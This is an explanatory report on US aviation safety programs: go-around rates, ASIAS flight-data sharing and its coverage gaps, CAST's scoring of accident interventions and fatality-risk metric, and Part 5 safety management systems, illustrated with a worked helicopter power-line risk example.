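Airlines generally tell crews on an unstable approach to go around, which means to break off the landing, climb and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that about 3 to 4% of approaches were unstable, and that crews continued about 97% of those to a landing. At the airline in the example, that would mean 291 landings and nine go-arounds from 300 unstable approaches.

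The project's survey of pilots suggested that many considered their company's limits unrealistic and saw little sign that managers cared whether they followed them. Experience probably also encourages pilots to continue, since nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. Go-arounds also carry risks, because crews seldom fly them and have to climb away close to the ground, often in busy airspace. A pilot who is slightly too fast at 1,000 feet when approaching a long, dry runway may be right to think that continuing is safer.

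That defence doesn't cover approach B, and it is unlikely to cover 97% of cases. Airlines had a precursor they could measure and a rule about what to do, yet crews nearly always ignored the rule. To change this, an airline needs to track how often approaches are unstable (30 per 1,000 flights in the example) and how often crews then go around (three per 100 unstable approaches). It might lower the first rate by asking controllers to stop keeping arriving aircraft too high. To raise the second, it needs better training or limits that pilots believe in.

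### Pooling the data

The airline in the example knows its own rate but not whether that rate is unusual. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*, counted 20 US airlines that routinely analysed flight recordings and 61 with programs for employee reports. Until that year, none of them had a robust way to compare its figures with the rest of the industry's.

Comparing its data with other airlines' helps an airline work out what is causing a problem. Suppose 90 of every 1,000 approaches it flies to a mountain airport are unstable. If the figure for other airlines there is 20, it should look at its own training and procedures. If their figures are also near 90, the more likely cause is the arrival route or the way controllers handle traffic, which one airline can't fix alone.

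The FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) in October 2007 to allow such comparisons. The FAA chose MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the agency, to build the system and hold the data. Airlines contribute flight recordings and the reports that employees file under Aviation Safety Action Programs. The program adds controllers' reports, radar tracks, weather records and public databases, including NASA's.

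Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before submitting data, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. MITRE then calculates the combined results and has to keep the underlying data confidential. It also has to make the data comparable. For example, airlines categorize similar employee reports differently, so MITRE uses automatic classification to sort them into a common set of categories. It also extracts locations that pilots mentioned only in their narratives.

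A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every analysis. Some analyses track known risks continuously, while others are done once, such as an early study of false warnings of high ground in northern California. The board sends findings about airlines to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decides whether anyone should act.

An airline that logs in can see its own figures beside the average for similar airlines, but it can't see any other airline's. MITRE therefore needs some way to tell which figures belong to which airline, so removing company names can't make the data anonymous to MITRE. The system depends on members trusting MITRE at least as much as on the removal of names.

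Members also meet privately twice a year at InfoShare, where airlines describe problems they have found and how they dealt with them. More than 800 people take part, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The next meeting can easily come too late for an urgent warning, such as United's about Dulles in 1974.

Since 2015 members have let analysts combine different records of the same flight, such as the aircraft's own recording, the radar track and the weather at the time. This is called fusion. According to the history published by ASIAS, it made possible a 2021 study of abnormal signals from the instrument landing system, the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. The study led to an FAA safety alert. An aircraft's recording might show it lurching off course on approach, but an analyst would need data from outside the aircraft to tell whether the beam or the autopilot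 was at fault.

### Who has joined, and which flights are missing

By its own account, ASIAS began with seven airlines that had signed agreements, but the inspector general's auditors counted 11 original members. The auditors counted 44 airlines by January 2013, and by then the program had recordings from over nine million flights.

Most of the growth since then has come from outside the airlines. In 2018 the FAA listed 46 scheduled airlines, 63 corporate and business operators, ten universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance companies. By September 2020 the number of airlines had fallen to 41, but ASIAS now has more than 220 operators of all kinds, including helicopter operators.

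Smaller operators took longer to persuade. When the program had 45 airlines, it had only 15 members from business aviation. Recruiters told the Flight Safety Foundation that operators feared others would misuse their data and doubted they would get much in return. Many also lacked the equipment. Until the early 2000s, most owners of private aircraft had no practical way to collect flight data routinely, according to the foundation. A database that the University of North Dakota built in 2013 now collects recordings from private flights and shares them with ASIAS.

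The FAA says that ASIAS members account for 99% of US airline operations. That figure covers any airline that contributes data, so it doesn't mean that ASIAS has recordings of 99% of flights. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that in 2013, members accounted for 95% of airline operations, but the program had recordings for only about 41%. Only 24 of the 44 airlines were submitting recordings. Some had no program for collecting them, and some older aircraft didn't have the equipment.

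MITRE told the auditors that 41% was a big enough sample to analyse trends across the airlines. It considered the gaps in coverage a bigger limitation than the number of flights. ASIAS had no recordings from some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. Several of these, such as the Saab 340 and the Beech 1900, were small turboprops that regional airlines flew.

The gaps can bias the results. Suppose that the recorded 41% of flights have 20 unstable approaches per 1,000 and the unrecorded 59% have 40. The true rate is then about 32 per 1,000, but analysts would report 20. Collecting data on millions more flights from the same airlines would make them more confident in the wrong rate. The only remedy is to record the aircraft that are now left out, and airlines may not be able to afford to equip old or small ones.

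Even among fleets with recorders, formats and units vary, and some aircraft don't record values that others do. In an example from the National Academies committee, a recorder may show that the autopilot changed mode without showing which button the pilot pressed, so an analyst can't tell whether the pilot asked for the change or the system made it automatically. If a pilot presses a button and nothing happens, the recording may not show it, although a safety analyst would want to know about that kind of confusion.

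### Who can act on the results

In 2013, most FAA inspectors never saw the confidential part of the pooled data, though they oversee individual airlines and would seem to be natural users of it. The FAA had only about 70 accounts for confidential data, mainly for people who worked on ASIAS or the joint safety team. Officials told auditors that airlines had never supplied the data for surveillance.

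The officials' concern was reasonable. Airlines and unions contribute data because they know who will see it and what for. The National Academies committee adds that without such protection, they might choose not to collect some of it. If an inspector used the pooled data to catch one airline, contributions could stop.

But the auditors recommended giving inspectors national trends with the identities removed, not individual airlines' data. If approaches in one type of aircraft were becoming less stable across the country, an inspector overseeing an airline that flew that type could ask what the airline was doing about it, without learning anything about its competitors. It is hard to see how this would have broken the promises that the FAA made to airlines.

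The auditors also surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 216 of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS said access to national trends would improve oversight. The survey measured what respondents expected, not whether oversight would improve, and only 53% of those contacted replied. More tellingly, about 37% of those who replied had never heard of ASIAS or did not know what it could do.

The FAA had promised in 2009 to give inspectors trends by the end of 2010, and later moved the date to December 2015. When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) looked again, inspectors received some ASIAS information but still had no access to national trends. The auditors also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

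In 2018, between the two audits, the FAA said that inspectors checked whether airlines had considered the risks identified by ASIAS and the joint safety team. Both accounts can be true, because inspectors can ask about a hazard once the joint team has announced it, but that doesn't help with a trend the team hasn't yet studied. Some airlines have filled part of the gap by letting inspectors see company data, and one opened dozens of its internal databases.

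The same problem affects people outside the FAA. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), on the January 2025 collision near Washington, listed a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues.

### Hazards that nobody has defined

Software that looks for exceedances can find only what somebody thought to define. In the example above, an approach that is nine knots fast, descending at 980 feet per minute and 0.9 dots high stays within every limit. But it is close to three limits at once, and may well be riskier than an approach that is 11 knots fast and otherwise perfect.

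A team can fix that gap by writing a rule that combines the measurements, but a hazard that no one has imagined is harder to address. Congress asked the National Academies for a ten-year series of reports on emerging risks in aviation. The first, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), concluded that ASIAS and the joint safety team mainly watched for known problems by flagging exceedances. The committee considered this valuable for immediate safety, but doubted that the two programs were the best place to look for unknown or rare hazards. It also thought that restrictions on who could take part kept out useful expertise, and suggested rotating members and consulting outside specialists in data analysis.

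Machine learning can search for hazards without someone defining each one first. An algorithm learns what ordinary flights look like and flags the ones that differ. In 2008 NASA researchers described sequenceMiner, a program that did this for thousands of flights using the order in which pilots pressed buttons. The National Academies committee describes one case the program found, in which a pilot pressed the autopilot switch numerous times 16 minutes before landing, then again at four minutes and at one minute. No existing limit would have caught this. An expert examined the case and confirmed that the pilot had been confused about what the autopilot was doing.

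This shows that the method can find a real problem that nobody had defined, but one confirmed case isn't enough to tell how well it would work in daily use. An airline would also need to know how many harmless flights the program flagged for each useful one, since an expert has to look at them all. An unusual flight isn't necessarily dangerous, as a crew might press buttons in an odd order because a controller changed their runway twice. An algorithm that learns from ordinary flights will also treat a bad habit as normal if most pilots have it.

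Sixteen years after sequenceMiner, the committee knew of no recent research by federal agencies on applying such methods to the full range of airline safety monitoring. It partly blamed confidentiality, which leaves outside researchers without public flight data. Its 2022 report had suggested that, where pooling is difficult, each airline could keep its data, run the same analysis as the others and share only the results. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASIAS started in a similar way, sending queries to airlines' private servers and getting back only combined answers.

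The FAA has repeatedly fallen behind its plans for more advanced analysis. In January 2013, it planned for ASIAS to search automatically for abnormal flights by 2016 and to estimate the likelihood of each dangerous situation by 2018. By the 2021 audit, the agency did not expect to integrate predictive capabilities fully until 2025. For 2025, the program's published history records only that ASIAS had begun to develop and deploy "enhanced, modernized" capabilities.

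## Choosing which hazards to fix: the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) receives ASIAS's findings about airlines, but it is ten years older than ASIAS and began with accident reports rather than pooled flight data. It developed a method for using those reports to draw up a short list of measures that airlines, manufacturers and the government would all agree to pay for.

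### Thirteen crashes in thirty months

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, describes this period and the response to it in AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. In February 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. A second commission, set up by Congress, wanted government and industry to agree on how to measure progress.

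Manufacturers and airlines already had a joint group. According to TR News, a transport research magazine, its founders wanted a "data-driven agenda" aimed at recurring causes of accidents. The FAA and NASA joined forces with this group in 1997, then brought in the Defense Department and the unions for pilots and controllers. CAST therefore arose from crashes, much as the later rules on pilots' hours did.

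CAST can't order anyone to act. It has one chair from government and one from industry, and each member organisation sends someone senior enough to commit its money and staff. Members agree to a measure only after seeing who would do what, by when and at what cost, and they then expect each other to carry it out. This can be much quicker than regulation. The rule on safety management systems, for example, took the FAA more than four years. Members also keep what they hear confidential, so an airline can admit to a problem in front of its competitors and its regulator.

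A group that works by consensus will probably struggle to adopt any measure that is very expensive for one member, however much it would help passengers. Members can also fail to keep their promises. Some participants doubted that the FAA would fund the measures it had agreed to, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors.

### From a crash to a list of remedies

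CAST started with three types of accident: controlled flight into terrain, loss of control in flight, and accidents during approach and landing. In controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as the crew of TWA Flight 514 did. The 2009 crash at Buffalo was a loss of control in flight. By GAO's count, the three types accounted for 58 of the 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997.

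For each type, CAST set up an analysis team to study accidents and propose remedies, and an implementation team to work out which were practical. The first analysis team, which studied crashes into terrain, used ten well-documented investigation reports from several countries. It broke each accident into a detailed sequence of events, identified what people had done wrong or failed to do, and proposed an intervention for each problem. Some of these problems were not explicit in the original reports, so the analysts were already using their own judgement.

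Applied to TWA Flight 514, the method might produce something like this:

| Event | Problem | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The controller clears the aircraft for the approach 44 miles out | The clearance includes no minimum altitude | Require controllers to give one |
| The captain reads 1,800 feet from the chart's side view | The side view covers only the last six miles | Show the earlier minimum altitudes there too |
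| The crew notice the 3,400-foot minimum but decide that the clearance overrides it | Crew and controller each think the other is responsible for avoiding the ground | Define "cleared for the approach" and train both groups on it |
| The aircraft descends towards the ridge | Nothing in the cockpit warns the crew in time | Install a terrain warning system |

Analysts then match the problems from each crash to standard problem statements so they can see how often each problem recurs. JHSAT (2012), a guide for teams that analyse helicopter accidents, lists much the same steps.

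This approach produces far more ideas than anyone can carry out. The terrain team proposed 106 interventions, the approach and landing team 192, and the loss-of-control team 292.

### Scoring the remedies

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) shows how the 192 interventions for approach and landing accidents became five projects. The analysis team had scored 171 of the interventions for effectiveness from 0 to 6, based on the accidents it had studied, and eight of these scored zero. It left the other 21 unscored, as possible research topics or additions to stronger measures.

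The implementation team sorted all 192 into 20 projects, such as crew training or aircraft design. Three or four members with relevant expertise then scored the feasibility of each intervention from 1 to 3 on six questions and took the average:

- Is it technically possible?
- Can someone pay for it?
- Will it work in daily operations?
- Can it be ready on time?
- Can it avoid a lengthy regulatory process?
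- Will the public accept it?

The whole team reviewed these scores and changed them until everyone could agree. It then multiplied the two numbers:

priority score = effectiveness (0 to 6) × feasibility (1 to 3)

The highest possible score is 18. After sorting the results, the team chose a cutoff of 5.1 and gave high priority to any project with at least one intervention that reached it. Thirteen of the 20 projects qualified. Earlier terrain projects or other programs already covered six of them, and the team dropped a seventh, on standard procedures, because other projects dealt with its main interventions. It recommended more research on an eighth, on systems that monitor the condition of aircraft parts. CAST approved the remaining five, on aircraft design, crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance procedures and safety culture. CAST calls the measures it adopts "safety enhancements".

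Under this formula, a weak but easy measure can outscore a powerful but difficult one. An intervention with an effectiveness of 5 and the lowest possible feasibility scores 5.0 and misses the cutoff. One with an effectiveness of 1.7 and the highest possible feasibility scores 5.1 and passes, although the team colour-codes its effectiveness red. The formula is reasonable for a group with a ten-year deadline, but it favours training and guidance over new equipment. The team partly offset this bias by recommending some promising but slow ideas as research.

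Flight data monitoring also did badly in this exercise. The interventions that involved it either had no score or missed the cutoff, though the terrain team had already adopted a project on it. Scoring a measure by whether it would have prevented particular crashes probably undervalues programs like this, because monitoring prevents crashes only if someone acts on what it finds.

### When two measures prevent the same crash

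Ranking interventions one at a time also ignores overlap. As the projects multiplied, CAST created a permanent measurement team to compare them. This team gives each past accident a severity score and estimates how much of its risk each project would remove. The basic calculation is:

risk removed by a project = sum over past accidents of (severity × share of that accident's risk removed)

Suppose that past approach and landing accidents add up to 10 units of severity. Flights into terrain account for 4 units, runway overruns for 2 and other accidents for 4. Experts score three measures as follows, with all the numbers invented:

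| Measure | Priority score | Terrain risk removed | Overrun risk removed | Total if adopted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning system | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 80% of 4 = 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Vertical guidance to the runway | 3 × 2 = 6 | 50% of 4 = 2.0 | 25% of 2 = 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Better reports of slippery runways | 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 | 0 | 60% of 2 = 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first two measures, terrain warnings and vertical guidance, pass the cutoff of 5.1. Their totals can't simply be added, because the sum of 5.7 units includes 5.2 units of terrain risk and there are only 4 to remove. Terrain warnings leave 0.8 units of terrain risk, and if the two measures work independently, vertical guidance removes half of that. The pair then removes 3.6 units of terrain risk and 0.5 of overrun risk, or 4.1 in total. Vertical guidance removes 2.5 units alone but adds only 0.9 once aircraft have terrain warnings.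 Better runway reports would add 1.2, so they would be the better second choice despite missing the cutoff.

The assumption that the two measures work independently is also a guess. Together they remove 3.7 units if vertical guidance helps only crews who would have responded to a terrain warning anyway, and 4.5 if it helps all the crews who would not have responded. The overlap also depends on how many aircraft have terrain warning equipment. If half of flights had terrain warnings, vertical guidance would add 1.7 units instead of 0.9, again assuming independence.

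The approach and landing team merged the projects that most obviously overlapped. It also tried to account for the earlier terrain projects when estimating how many landing accidents its own projects would prevent.

CAST then compared the risk removed with the cost. According to AeroSafety World, the measurement team estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that the full plan would reduce this to $32. At 2007 traffic levels, that would save more than $670 million a year, against a total cost of $540 million spread over 13 years. Even if the experts had estimated twice the real benefits, the finished plan would have paid for itself in under two years. The overall saving doesn't show that every measure in the plan was worth its cost, but CAST did leave out many proposals because they would have cost a lot and removed little additional risk.

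### Checking that airlines follow through

Each project has a lead organisation that tracks deadlines and reports delays. For the crew training project, an airline trade association was to write a training guide by June 2001. The FAA would then publish a bulletin "strongly recommending" the training, which would remain voluntary. It would find out in October which airlines weren't providing the training, and check again the following August.

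Tracking whether safety measures are adopted is easier than tracking whether they work. In 2000, GAO audited the wider FAA initiative that included CAST. Five of the initiative's teams had started to put measures into effect, but only one had a way to tell whether they were working. GAO's follow-up found that by October that year the FAA had three ways of judging effectiveness: compliance with the plan, predicted effectiveness and risk management. The first two don't show whether a measure has made flying safer.

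### From accident reports to flight data

In its early studies, CAST mostly analyzed past accidents. Its original baseline was fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft from 1987 to 1996. A team studying turbulence also worked from accidents. Turbulence had killed only four people in 50 years but caused the largest share of serious injuries.

The first team to use incidents as well was the one on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person creates a risk of collision on a runway. Its report led to seven projects. Matthews says it proposed 22 interventions, while ALPA's *Runway Incursions*, an article from the main US airline pilots' union, says the implementation team considered 115. CAST approved the implementation team's report in March 2003 and later asked its measurement team to find a way to use incident data to identify risks before they caused accidents.

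ASIAS gave CAST much more of this data after 2007. A joint group on cockpit automation, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), used operational data as well as safety data to develop its 18 recommendations. In 2014 CAST published a study of accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's attitude (how it was tilted) or energy (whether it had enough speed and height). Feary, Mumaw and Billman note in *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement* that the study introduced a new category of safety enhancement for research.

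With flight data, CAST can monitor the precursors that its accident studies suggest. If crews in past terrain accidents descended below a safe altitude, analysts can look for ordinary flights that did the same. A terrain warning is a convenient sign of this. The United crew who descended too early towards Dulles in October 1974 would probably have set one off in a modern aircraft. For loss of control, analysts could count stall warnings or extreme bank angles.

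Suppose aircraft approaching a mountain airport receive 30 terrain warnings per 100,000 arrivals. Analysts reject ten as false, which leaves 20. CAST recommends a new arrival procedure that experts expect to halve the risk. A year later the rate is 16 per 100,000, a fall of only 20%. This seems to show that the experts were too optimistic, but if only 40% of flights used the new procedure, it is exactly what they predicted:

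expected rate = old rate × (1 − effectiveness × share of flights using the measure) = 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 16

CAST should then push for wider adoption and keep the effectiveness score unchanged. If every flight had used the procedure, a rate of 16 would be a good reason to cut the estimated effectiveness from 50% to 20%, to the extent that warnings predict accidents.

Trends in terrain warnings are also hard to interpret, because the warning system is itself a safety enhancement. As more airlines install it, recorded warnings rise even if crews are flying more safely, so analysts should count only flights in aircraft that have the system.

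### Measuring risk in planeloads

The White House commission's goal was about the rate of fatal accidents, and GAO described it as fatal accidents per million flight hours. GAO also found that, three years into the work, the FAA and the Department of Transportation still hadn't agreed on how to measure progress. CAST came to use a different measure, called fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died:

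fatality risk = sum over accidents of (people on board who died ÷ people on board)

If everyone on board dies, the accident counts as 1 full planeload equivalent. If 20 of the 200 people on board die, it counts as 0.1. The Colgan Air crash counts as 1 because all 49 people on board died. The death on the ground doesn't affect the figure. The 2009 ditching of a US Airways jet in the Hudson River, which everyone survived, counts as 0.

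The choice of measure can change which of two years looks safer. In one year, four accidents each kill one of the 100 people on board. In another, a single crash kills all 100. The first year has four times as many fatal accidents, but its fatality risk is 0.04, compared with 1 for the second.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto*, a chart that breaks risk down by type of accident, covers 65 accidents to US airline flights. Together they killed the equivalent of 13.9 full planeloads of people, or about 0.2 per accident, so most people on board must have survived in most of these accidents. If airlines made about ten million flights a year, a person on a randomly chosen flight had roughly a 1 in 17 million chance of dying in an accident.

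Fatality risk has the advantage that a crash doesn't count for more just because the aircraft was large or full. But CAST's accident data have included cargo flights since the beginning, so the loss of a freighter with two pilots counts as much as the loss of an airliner with 300 people on board, which can seem perverse. The measure is also volatile, since one crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the total, more than the average of 0.6 a year from 2000 to 2022.

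### How far to trust the scores

The approach and landing implementation team had 22 members, about half from the FAA and most of the others from airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions. They knew the subject well, but many worked for organisations that would have to pay for the measures they were scoring. CAST's 2007 membership list includes no passenger group.

CAST could also take credit for work others had already done. Three of the four actions in its 2001 maintenance project had completion dates between March 1997 and April 1998, before CAST had set up the team that analysed approach and landing accidents. The project's stated purpose was to re-emphasise existing rules. That may have been useful, but it is hard to say how many more accidents it prevented than the existing guidance would have alone.

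The method also gives a lot of weight to the kinds of accident that have already happened. GAO warned in 2000 that past accidents might not predict future ones, because traffic was growing and the industry was changing. The 2000–2022 chart has no category for midair collisions, so a ranking based only on that chart would have given them no weight. In January 2025, a midair collision near Washington killed everyone on board an airliner. CAST's data for 1987 to 2000 did include midair collisions, and a team on remaining risks had worked on them.

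CAST's defenders can reply that monitoring lets it correct bad scores and notice new risks. This is a good reply where a precursor is frequent enough for analysts to count, as with terrain warnings. Monitoring works less well for the safety culture project, which aimed to make airline chief executives "more visible and more effective" in promoting safety. It is also slow to help with new technology. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2015 that it might take until 2035 for airlines to widely adopt some of the technology CAST's experts had chosen to prevent loss of control.

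The scores matter even more when CAST uses them to judge its own success. In 2007 its measurement team estimated that the plan had reduced risk by 73%. The team applied expert scores and levels of adoption to the accidents of 1987 to 2000, so the figure was a prediction of what the measures should have achieved. Matthews also presents it as the decline that actually occurred. CAST later claimed a reduction of 83%, which needs checking against the accidents that followed.

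### The second goal and the new structure

CAST's second goal was to cut fatality risk by another 50% by 2025. CAST appears not to have published a result. The 2000–2022 chart can't show whether the goal was met, because it ends too early and combines 23 years into one total. The answer may also depend on whether CAST uses 2025 alone or an average of several years, since the January 2025 collision by itself adds a full planeload to that year's figure.

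The FAA and industry have set up the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. Commercial UAV News, a drone industry publication, reported in spring 2026 that the new team brought CAST and the teams for private aviation, helicopters and drones into a single national structure. A central registry will collect safety issues, rank them and send each one to the team best placed to handle it. VAI (2026), a helicopter trade association, describes the new body as an "oversight or support team" for the existing teams, and still lists CAST among them.

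The new structure could help with hazards that fall between two teams, such as a collision between an airliner and a helicopter. Like ASIAS, it depends on voluntary contributions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to protect information sent to the new team against public disclosure, as it already protects airlines' flight recordings.

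## Making an organisation act: safety management systems

CAST chooses remedies for problems that the whole industry shares. Many hazards are local, such as a badly calibrated tool in one factory, and somebody inside the company has to notice them and pay to fix them. In 1974, United's internal reporting program received the warning about Dulles, and the airline notified its crews. But no rule required United to estimate the risk or check later whether crews were still making the mistake.

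A safety management system (SMS) is meant to add those steps. The current American requirements are in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*).

### Four components and one accountable executive

The first component is a safety policy, which sets out the company's safety objectives, its rules for reporting hazards and the behaviour it will punish. An "accountable executive" signs the policy. This person must have final authority over operations, control the company's money and staff, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

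The second component, safety risk management, covers finding a hazard, rating the risk and designing a control. Companies must do this before they introduce a new system or procedure and when someone reports a problem. They must also specify which levels of management may accept a risk.

For safety assurance, the company monitors its operations, investigates incidents, runs a confidential reporting system and looks for controls that aren't working. Managers chosen by the accountable executive do most of this and report to the executive, who must order corrections when performance is poor. The last component, safety promotion, consists of training staff and telling them about hazards and why procedures have changed.

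A coalition of drone companies asked the FAA why one person had to hold all the executive's powers, since many companies have separate heads of finance and personnel. The FAA kept the requirement. Its advantage is that the person responsible for safety can't blame inaction on someone else who controls the budget.

### From ICAO's standards to the 2027 deadline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published its safety management standards, Annex 19, in July 2013. They bind governments, which must then write rules for companies. According to ICAO, an amendment adopted in 2016 extended safety management systems to makers of engines and propellers. Another amendment becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). Part of it concerns how governments manage changes in their own safety programs.

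In the United States, the FAA started a voluntary trial of safety management systems in 2007. The Colgan crash later led to a rule that made them compulsory for airlines, and by 2018 every airline had a system that the agency accepted.

Manufacturers came under the requirement because of two more crashes. After the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave companies that both design and build aircraft four years to adopt an SMS. The FAA missed that date. Its rule, FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), took effect on 28 May 2024 and set these deadlines:

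- Airlines had to update their existing systems by 28 May 2025.
- Commuter, on-demand and air tour operators must have a system, and declare that it complies, by 28 May 2027.
- Existing manufacturers covered by the rule had to submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and must have the system working by 28 May 2027.

The extension covers almost 1,850 commuter and on-demand operators and more than 700 air tour companies, according to NBAA (2024), a trade group for business aviation. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* reports that more than a quarter of the helicopter and other vertical-flight operators surveyed were unprepared for the mandate or only getting started. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) says that most operators had not yet said they would meet it, though they still have months to do so.

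### One hazard, from report to review

The FAA illustrates the process with an imaginary air tour company that has two helicopters and four pilots. A pilot reports a new power line across a canyon on the tour route, with no markers to make it visible. The company calls the power company and learns that the line is half an inch thick and that nobody knows when the markers will arrive. It judges that hitting the line is highly likely and would be catastrophic, so it changes the route. The FAA says the company could record all of this in a notebook.

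The FAA's version stays in words, but a company can also put numbers on its estimates. Suppose it flies 2,000 tours a year through the canyon, one tour in 100 passes low enough to hit the line, and one in 1,000 of those low passes does hit it:

strikes per year = 2,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.02, or one every 50 years

The company then looks up the result in a risk matrix, a table that combines severity and likelihood into a rating. Part 5 doesn't require a matrix or say what risk is acceptable, so the company draws its own:

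| Expected frequency | Minor damage | Serious injury | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Low | Medium | High |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Low | Low | Low |

Under this company's policy, the chief pilot may accept a low risk, only the owner may accept a medium one, and nobody may accept a high one. The power line is a high risk, so the tours can't continue unless the company adds a control.

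The company considers two controls. It could tell pilots to cross the canyon well above the line, which might cut low passes from one tour in 100 to one in 1,000. The residual risk, which is the risk left with the control in place, would be one strike every 500 years, rated medium. Or it could send tours around the canyon. If one tour in 100 still went through by mistake, the residual risk would be one strike every 5,000 years, rated low. The detour burns more fuel and passengers lose the view, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer the first option.

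Part 5 requires the company to work out whether the residual risk is acceptable before it puts the control into effect. It should also check whether the detour creates a new hazard, for instance by sending its helicopters across another operator's route. If it chooses the detour, its record might contain:

- **Hazard:** unmarked power line across the canyon, reported by a pilot on 3 June
- **Initial risk:** deaths, once in 50 years, high
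- **Control:** detour around the canyon from 4 June
- **Residual risk:** deaths, once in 5,000 years, low
- **Accepted by:** Ana Ruiz, chief pilot
- **Indicator:** share of tours that enter the canyon, from GPS tracks, with a limit of 1%
- **Review:** 4 September, or earlier if the power company fits markers

At the September review, the tracks show that 30 of 500 tours, or 6%, went through the canyon. Passengers had kept asking to see it. If the other estimates still hold, the residual risk is about one strike every 830 years, which is medium, so Ruiz can no longer accept it. The owner has to enforce the detour, find another control or accept the risk herself.

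Part 5 requires much of this, including reassessment when a control proves ineffective. It requires the company to say which levels of management can accept risks, but it doesn't require a name beside each decision or a fixed review date. A company that omits both can comply and still have nobody who feels obliged to look at the power line again.

### How one guess changes the decision

Nobody has data on how often a low pass hits this particular line. If the true figure is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, every estimate moves up one row in the matrix:

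| Option | If 1 low pass in 1,000 hits the line | If 1 low pass in 100 hits the line |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Once in 50 years: high | Once in 5 years: high |
| Tell pilots to cross higher | Once in 500 years: medium | Once in 50 years: high |
| Detour | Once in 5,000 years: low | Once in 500 years: medium |

The owner's own policy lets her accept the plan to cross higher if she uses the lower figure, but forbids it if she uses the higher one. An owner who wants to keep selling canyon tours can choose the lower figure, and no one can disprove it.

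The ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a pilot flying alone has a fatal accident on one route once in 90 years, while on another route a full helicopter crashes once in 110 years, killing all seven people on board. The first risk is rated high and the second medium, though the second kills nearly six times as many people a year on average. The same rating can also cover very different risks, since a fatal accident every 110 years and one every 900 years are both rated medium.

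Another problem is that companies usually rate hazards one at a time. Ten hazards that each cause a fatal accident once in 200 years are each rated medium. Together they cause one every 20 years, which would be rated high for a single hazard. A manager can therefore lower a rating by splitting a hazard into smaller ones.

Despite these weaknesses, the matrix is useful because it is quick, four pilots can use it, and it settles who has to make the decision. In the example, continuing without a control is unacceptable under either estimate, so the company doesn't need a better estimate to know it must act. When the rating does depend on the guess, it is sensible to collect data or choose a control that is acceptable either way, which here is the detour.

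### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as accidents or injuries. A leading indicator measures something expected to change before the harm does, such as how often flight recordings show unstable approaches or other departures from set limits.

For the tour company, power line strikes are the lagging indicator. Even with no control, it would have a 98% chance of going a year without a strike. With the detour working as planned, the chance would be above 99.9%. A year without a strike is therefore almost no evidence of whether the detour works, whereas the GPS tracks showed the problem in three months.

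A leading indicator is useful only if it is connected to the accident. The share of pilots who have read the memo about the power line is easy to measure, but it could reach 100% while they still fly through the canyon. Reading the memo is a step towards safety, but the company should care more about where the helicopters fly.

Companies can also pick indicators that make them look good. Part 5 lets each company set its own safety objectives and judge itself against them. An airline could loosen its limits for a stable approach, and its figures would improve without any pilot flying differently. Managers rewarded for closing hazard reports quickly may close them without fixing the hazards, and managers rewarded for receiving fewer reports may discourage people from filing them. One way to test an indicator is to ask what value would make the company change something, and whether the indicator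 has ever led to a change.

### Telling the organisation that can fix it

The 2024 rule added section 5.57, which requires a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of the company's knowledge, could address it. Interfacing persons are people or organisations, such as an airport, a repair shop or the aircraft's manufacturer, that contribute to the safety of the company's aviation products or services.

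The FAA gives the example of an air ambulance company whose helicopter nearly flies into the ground. The company finds that the terrain warning system's volume fluctuates, so the crew can sometimes barely hear it. It inspects the wiring, finds no damage and suspects a design or production defect. The helicopter's manufacturer explains that a previous owner had the system installed. The company then finds the system's maker and sends it the report, with the crew's names and other confidential details removed.

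The helicopter operator doesn't have to tell others that use the same warning system, because they don't contribute to the safety of its flights. By the same reasoning, section 5.57 would have required United to tell the FAA, but not TWA, about the approach to Dulles. The duty is only to warn those who might remove the hazard, so everyone else stays exposed until it is removed.

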